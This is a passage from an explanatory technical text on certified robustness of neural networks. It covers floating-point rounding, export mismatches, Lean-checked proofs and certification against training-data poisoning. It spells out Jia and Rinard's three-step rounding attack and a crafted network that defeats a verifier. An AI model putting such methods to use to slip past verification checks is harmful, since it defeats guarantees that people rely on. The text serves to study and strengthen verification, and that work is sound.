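and V still decreases if the sum is less than m. The scalar controller from the previous section, which moves every state in [−1, 1] into [−0.5, 0.5], has a margin of 0.5. It keeps the state in [−1, 1] despite an unmodelled push of up to 0.5 per step, but a push of 0.6 could move the state from 1 to 1.1.

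Noise limits need the same check. The certificate for the fuel sensor described earlier covers a 1% variation in one sensor's readings, a limit based on observed noise. If that sensor drifts by 2% as it ages, the bound on the average error no longer applies.

### The program that runs

Most verifiers analyse an exported copy of a network. George and colleagues describe how the copy can differ from the original. Some export tools record the operations of one run, so they miss any branch that the run didn't take. The copy may also pad images differently, apply the wrong attention mask or skip a preprocessing step. A certificate for such a copy may not hold for the original network.

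Even a perfect copy can behave differently because of rounding. IBP's soundness proof assumes exact real numbers, but most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. The usual single-precision format keeps about seven decimal digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different scores.

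Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack. (This is Kai Jia; Robin Jia led the work on synonyms.) Their target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken a certified image until MIPVerify only just certifies it.
2. Search the box around the darkened image for the point with the smallest classification margin, which is almost zero.
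3. Make random changes of about 10^−7 to small patches of that point, staying inside the box, and keep the changes that reduce the margin.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five common programs for computing the convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside a box that MIPVerify had certified. In 18 of these, the point from step 2 was already misclassified. They found misclassified images in 32 of the 64 cases for the program with the largest rounding errors, which uses a fast method called Winograd convolution. Their method deliberately creates borderline images, so these results don't mean that a quarter of all certificates are false, but an attacker can choose such images too.

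Loose bounds gave some protection here. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because a loose bound cannot certify an image whose true margin is almost zero. Plain IBP is usually even looser, so it probably would not have certified them either.

This protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with two scores, a constant of 10^−7 and the output of a neuron that stays at zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN certified that the constant is always the higher score, but in all five programs rounding errors could raise the neuron's output above 10^−7 and change the label. A company that accepts networks from outsiders because they have a certificate would be exposed to this attack.

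A sound program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For example, the single-precision number nearest to 0.1 is slightly above it, so ordinary rounding would make a lower bound of 0.1 too high. Jia and Rinard point out that verifying a slightly larger box than necessary does not guarantee soundness.

Outward rounding in the verifier makes the bounds valid for the network in exact arithmetic. For the certificate to cover the deployed program, each interval must also contain every value that the program's own rounding could produce. Whether the intervals do so depends on how the program does its arithmetic, so switching to Winograd convolution or 16-bit numbers can invalidate the certificate.

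Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting activations to multiples of s_0 and weights to multiples of s_1. Every exact sum of their products is then a multiple of s_0·s_1. As long as the program's error is less than half of s_0·s_1, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. Training and verifying such networks has received less study.

Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates for long contexts apply to the network in real arithmetic, not to a deployed single-precision version. They rechecked the reported certificates with outward rounding, except for some that they list. They also measured how loose IBP is at a perturbation radius of 10^−8. Single-precision numbers near 1 are roughly 10^−7 apart, so a deployed network could not represent such a change to inputs of that size.

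### Checking the proof itself

A verifier can also contain ordinary programming errors. The appendix to the anti-jamming study gives an interval rule that is wrong for negative weights. An attempt to prove that rule correct in Lean would fail.

George and colleagues built TorchLean, a framework that defines a network in Lean as a graph of basic operations and uses that graph to run, train and verify the network. They also prove in Lean that the interval rule is sound for many operations. An outside verifier can still do the hard search, but Lean checks the bounds it returns, so the user has to trust only the checker and the definitions.

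The networks certified so far are small. George and colleagues certified a linear classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits at a radius of 0.02. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean confirmed the certificate for 318 of them, in about 0.03 milliseconds each. On 30 properties of larger MNIST networks, TorchLean's IBP proved none and its version of CROWN proved six. An outside program found bounds that would prove 13, but Lean must replay those bounds before they count as checked.

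Users must still trust some of the arithmetic. The MNIST checks use the computer's own floating-point numbers, and Lean's core, the small program that checks each step of a proof, cannot verify their arithmetic. TorchLean also includes an exact model of single-precision arithmetic, written in Lean, but it is slow. In one comparison, a stage of controller training took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in Python. The proof also doesn't cover code for graphics processors.

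### What a percentage counts

A certified share may be measured on the full test set or only on a sample of it. The best film-review classifier of Jia and colleagues has a certified share of 74%, measured on 1,000 reviews drawn at random from the test set. With a sample of this size, the share for the full test set could easily be two or three points higher or lower. For sentence pairs, they used all 9,824 test examples.

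For the congestion controller, the certified share refers either to time steps on emulated links or to parts of the range of delays, and the two can differ greatly. If a verifier proves 45 of 50 parts at every time step, it certifies 90% of the parts but no complete time step. For a system that moves through a region of states, certifying 99% of the region can also mislead, because the system may spend most of its time in the other 1%.

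An average, like the error bound for the fuel sensor, can also hide much larger errors in individual cases.

### New inputs

If new reviews resemble the test reviews, about the same share of them should be certifiable. But this statistical estimate does not identify which ones. A service that needs a guarantee for a particular review has to run IBP on that review, which takes milliseconds.

A new input has no known label, so the certificate can only show that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for changes to training data. They call a prediction "certified stable" if no allowed change alters it, and "certified correct" if it also matches the known label.

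An attacker may already have altered the new input. A certificate for the altered input still covers the original if the box around every input has the same radius and the attacker stayed within that radius. For example, if the altered input is within 0.1 of the original in every coordinate, the original is also within 0.1 of the altered input, so a certificate of radius 0.1 for the altered input shows that both receive the same label.

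One word can list another as a synonym without appearing on that word's list. Jia and colleagues list up to eight nearest neighbours for each word. An isolated word's nearest neighbour may be in a dense cluster, where every word has eight closer neighbours. An attacker can then replace the isolated word with that neighbour, but the neighbour's list does not include the isolated word. A certificate for the altered text may therefore not cover the original text.

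### Changes to the training data

All the certificates so far treat the network's weights as fixed, so they don't cover data poisoning, in which an attacker changes some of the training examples. A poisoned network may behave normally until a particular pattern appears in the input.

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) applies interval bounds to the training process itself. It places an interval around every weight and updates these intervals at each training step:

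1. Run IBP with intervals for the weights as well as for any inputs and labels that the attacker could change.
2. Propagate intervals backwards to bound each example's gradient, which determines how that example changes the weights.
3. Bound the average gradient of the batch, assuming that the attacker changes the n examples that matter most for each weight.
4. Subtract the gradient interval, multiplied by the learning rate, from the weight interval.

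The final box contains every set of weights that an allowed change to the training data could produce. If all of them give an input the same label, poisoning cannot change that prediction.

If the attacker can replace examples with anything, a single example could have an unlimited gradient, so AGT clips every entry of each gradient to between −κ and κ. Replacing n examples in a batch of b can then directly shift each entry of the average gradient by at most 2nκ/b, so larger batches give tighter bounds.

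The intervals are loose for the same reason as in a closed loop. Step 4 ignores that training pulls a weight back towards a good value, much as a controller corrects a state. Suppose a network has one weight w, the loss is ½(w − a)² for a constant a, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is w − a, so each step multiplies the difference between two possible weights by 0.9. Interval subtraction instead multiplies the interval's width by 1.1. After 50 steps, the true difference is 0.5% of its original size, but the interval is 117 times as wide as at the start.

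Sosnin and colleagues measured how loose the bounds were on a model with ten weights and 128 training examples, where the attacker could flip one label. They could try all 128 flips and compare the results with the bounds.

| Method | Total width of the weight intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear programming | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact optimisation | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

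IBP's intervals are about 22 times too wide in total. The bounds were still useful on a larger task, training a network to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans. The network had already trained on three of the four classes of scan. Only its last layer was then trained further, on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the fourth class. An attacker could mislabel scans from this fourth class. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before this extra training. The guarantee was much weaker if the attacker could also alter test images. Even with clean training data, changes of 0.009 per pixel reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

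On handwritten digits, an older method called DPA gave stronger guarantees against flipped labels than AGT. DPA trains many networks on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. It needed 3,000 networks and about 20 hours, while AGT took a few seconds and certified a single network.

An AGT certificate applies to one particular training run, because it assumes that the starting weights, the order of the examples and the training settings stay fixed. It allows n changed examples in each batch, but the guarantee covers only n changes across the whole dataset, because they could all fall into the same batch. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) makes the certificate exact by encoding all of training and testing as one optimisation problem. The method is limited to small linear models and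 still covers only one random seed.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate gives a distance from the input within which the model's label cannot change. It does not establish whether the label is right or whether someone has already altered the input, so even an altered image that the model misclassifies can have a certificate. They also warn that certificates can help attackers, because someone who can see the certified radius knows that no change within it will succeed and can start searching just outside it. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

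The main concern is that people may misunderstand the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certified may drop other protections, leaving the model open to attacks that the certificate does not cover.

A limited guarantee is still worth having because it rules out every failure in the stated set. In the typo experiments described earlier, a network trained on attacks seemed far more robust when tested with one attack than an exhaustive check showed it to be. A certificate cannot overstate robustness this way because it doesn't depend on how well someone searches for failures.

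Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection helps, but they expect the false sense of security to outweigh it. They also consider the defence that certificates are currently meant for technical users who know the limits, and answer that less technical people will come to rely on them. These are predictions about behaviour, which they support mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising. The mathematics isn't in dispute. If an attacker's possible changes all lie within the certified set, the certificate rules out a changed label. The danger they describe comes from a certificate whose limits the user doesn't know, so anyone who publishes one should state:

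- the exact property, and the set of altered inputs with its radius or substitution list
- for a controller, the plant model, the noise limits and the number of time steps
- which version of the network the verifier analysed, including any preprocessing
- the program and number format in which the network will run, and whether the bounds account for their rounding
- whether any step relies on sampling, and with what confidence
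- what the certified share counts, how the cases were chosen, and how many of the rest are known violations
- whether the proof covers changes to the training data, and for which training run
- the network's ordinary accuracy or performance, since a network that always gives the same answer is easy to certify
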